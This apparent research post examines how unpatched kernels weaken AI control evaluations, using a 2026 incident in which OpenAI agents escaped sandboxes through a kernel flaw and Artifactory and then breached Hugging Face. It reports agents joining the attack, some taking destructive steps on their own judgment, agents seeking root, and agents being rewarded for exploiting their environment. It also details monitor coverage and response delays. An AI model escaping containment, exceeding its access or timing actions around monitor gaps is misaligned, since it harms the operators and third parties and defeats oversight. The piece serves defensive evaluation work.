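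If usable flaws appear at a steady rate of *r* per year, as the earlier exposure estimate assumed, the chance that no new one appears within *t* years of a test is exp(−*rt*).

| Time since the test | Two usable flaws a year | Six usable flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 85% | 61% |
| 90 days | 61% | 23% |
| One year | 14% | 0.2% |

At six flaws a year, a new one is more likely than not to appear within about six weeks, and at two a year, within about four months. An annual review would come too late in both cases.

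A new flaw invalidates the result only until the owner installs the fix and restarts the machine. The host is then roughly as safe as it was on the day of the test, and it may be safer if the evaluator tested it just before a maintenance window, when it lacked many patches. Over time, though, results tend to become too favorable, because an evaluator who finds a usable flaw will probably have it fixed before testing, but possibly nobody is checking for later flaws. Exploit code for the flaw later used at OpenAI became public on July 4, so an evaluator who had checked an affected host on July 3 would have had a valid result for one day.

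After the incidents, OpenAI also concluded that it isn't enough to establish a security guarantee once, because production environments change quickly and gaps can open through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes. It recommends that organizations continually use their own AI agents to try to break the guarantees they rely on. The gaps OpenAI describes come mostly from changes that staff make. A newly published flaw can open a gap without any change to the machine, which makes it easier to miss.

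### What a separate kernel changes

Isolation is the best answer to much of this. In his talk, Bhardwaj compared containers with two stronger forms of isolation. Google's gVisor puts a layer of software between a program and the host's kernel. This layer handles many of the program's requests itself, so an attacker may have to get through it before reaching the kernel. A micro virtual machine gives each sandbox its own kernel, which the processor helps keep separate from the host.

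Bhardwaj said that a micro virtual machine makes escape substantially harder but not impossible, since an agent that became root inside it would still need a way through the virtualization software. This helps control evaluations because *h* no longer depends on every local flaw in the agent's own kernel. It depends mostly on flaws in the layer between the two kernels, which are far fewer.

The host's patch state still matters. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) tested an OpenAI cyber model on a developer's Linux computer. The host's patch level determined whether the agent could use known flaws to escape a virtual machine or had to find new ones, although its first attempt only crashed the host. OpenAI's red-team agents also escaped from hardened virtual machines, but DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) notes that they were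 told to look for weaknesses, that they sometimes had the source code, and that fixes followed. Other users of the same open-source software then have to install those fixes, so the isolation layer has its own patch delay.

A separate kernel also doesn't protect the services that a sandbox is allowed to contact. In July, agents left OpenAI's sandboxes through Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need this connection. They could have asked a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. That would have been slower, and OpenAI had wanted agents to install packages during their tasks, but it would have removed the route the agents took.

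On July 19 the agents used the kernel flaw to break out of a container that belonged to Artifactory. A rule that put only the sandboxes in micro virtual machines would have left that container on a shared kernel. In response, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment, and its August rules extend stronger isolation to software that an agent could compromise by sending it output.

### Monitoring and the time it takes to stop an agent

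Safeguards that monitor the model itself don't depend on a secure kernel on the machine where its commands run. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its actions. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. It estimates that all this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Gaining root on a sandbox host would not in itself let an agent alter these monitors.

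OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the July evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the behavior was visible in the models' reasoning, but weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI made the assessment after studying this one in detail.

On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. But by DIGIT's account, the job stopped only about two and a half hours after the first connection, more than two hours after the person began investigating. In August, OpenAI had set the expectation that staff would pause a job within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they could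 show that the alert was false.

OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the servers that run the model, so it works whether or not a researcher's program has a stop function. It shortens the time between the order and the stop, but most of the delay in September came before the order.

Monitoring response times matter because local privilege escalation can be quick. A 2025 model took an average of 19 minutes to reproduce a kernel flaw from its patch, and running a finished exploit should take less. If detection takes 15 minutes and the response takes two hours, monitoring might not prevent an agent from becoming root. It could still limit what the agent does afterward, which would often cause most of the harm.

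Safeguards that act before a command runs avoid this delay. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to have auto-review on. An evaluator could count such a safeguard in *p*, but should test it against local exploits before assuming that it also lowers *h*.

### Whether the model tries

A missing patch increases what an agent could gain from attempting privilege escalation, but it doesn't make the agent want to try. Control evaluations deliberately leave out the question of motive by assuming that the model works against its safeguards. A company that wants to estimate its actual risk also has to consider how likely the model is to do so, which it can't learn from patch data.

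The message board that agents improvised during the July incidents shows how differently agents can behave when given the same opportunity. Some agents that came across it joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, others read the messages, reasoned that the activity was unethical and declined to take part. A few took destructive steps to stop other agents from transferring private data. No one could have predicted from a host's patch state which agents would do what.

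An agent may also seek root access without hostile intent. In his July 1 talk, Bhardwaj warned that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by trying to get root.

During training, however, the state of the machine could affect a model's later behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some had been rewarded for it, which can reinforce the habit. Such attempts are more likely to succeed, and so to earn a reward, on a machine with unpatched flaws. No published case seems to trace a model's habits to a missing patch, but the possibility is a reason to keep training machines up to date even when they hold nothing worth stealing.

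### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI tightened isolation first. On July 20, it required every workload in the affected research environment to use a micro virtual machine and initially blocked all outgoing network traffic. In August, it was still holding back a significant number of Astra workloads until they met the new standard. Its new design assumes that an agent may compromise a service or a whole server, and uses independent layers of protection to contain the damage. This effectively drops the assumption that the host is sound. OpenAI is also adding sensors on host machines to detect privilege escalation, though an agent with root access might be able to interfere with them.

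OpenAI now combines a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary for research, and has its strongest models test them continually. After the September incident, it paused training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

OpenAI has also automated much of its work finding and fixing flaws. Its agents identify problems, try to reproduce them, find the responsible team and write a patch, while people review important changes. On the first day of its security sprint, teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. The acceptance rate for ownership assignments rose to 90.6%, and staff had to roll back only 0.53% of fixes. The low rollback rate is encouraging for anyone who fears that faster patching will break systems, although OpenAI was fixing software it knew well and could test.

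Other companies may find OpenAI's pace harder to copy than its method. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI advises them to start with their highest-priority systems and with scans that make no changes, then automate gradually. The article also lists ordinary patching among the basic practices OpenAI continues to invest in.

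The third change concerns evidence. A safety case, already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release.

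A safety case that relies on isolation should also include evidence about the host. Unlike most of the other evidence, this would need frequent updates, because a virtual machine that had no known flaws when it was reviewed may have a published one a month later.

### What an evaluator could record

Five pieces of information would let a reader judge how far a control evaluation depends on its host.

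The age of the running kernel is the number of days since the release of the version in memory, not the newest version on disk. Live patches need a separate entry. The number of days since the last update shows how well the owner maintains the rest of the system. A machine that installs updates every night but never restarts can score well on this measure and badly on kernel age.

The list of published flaws that remain unpatched should come from the distribution's security notices, not from version numbers alone. It should include flaws that don't yet have a fix or a CVE number, and mark which flaws have public exploit code. The entry for isolation should state which kernel the agent's commands run on, which services the agent can contact and where the monitors run. For a virtual machine, the evaluator would record the kernel and its flaws for both the guest and the host.

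The last entry is a review date and the events that would bring it forward. These should include the release of public exploit code for a local flaw in the running kernel, and any change to the system image, isolation or permitted services. A KEV listing can come too late to serve as a trigger, as it did for the flaw used at OpenAI.

Such a record might look like this for an imaginary company that tested an agent on one machine and plans to run it on 40 servers.

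| | Test machine | 40 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the running kernel | 12 days | 10 to 95 days |
| Days since the last update | 3 | 1 to 40 |
| Published local flaws open | None | None on 31 servers, one to four on 9 |
| Of these, with public exploit code | None | One flaw, on 6 servers |
| Isolation | Micro virtual machine, host kernel also 12 days old | Container on a shared kernel |
| Monitors | On a separate machine | On the same server as the agent |
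| Next review | In 30 days, or on a new public exploit | The same |

The test result would not carry over to any of the 40 servers as currently set up, because the agent would share a kernel with its monitors. Restarting the six most exposed servers into a patched kernel would fix the most urgent problem. Moving the monitors to another machine would help protect all 40, including against unpublished flaws.
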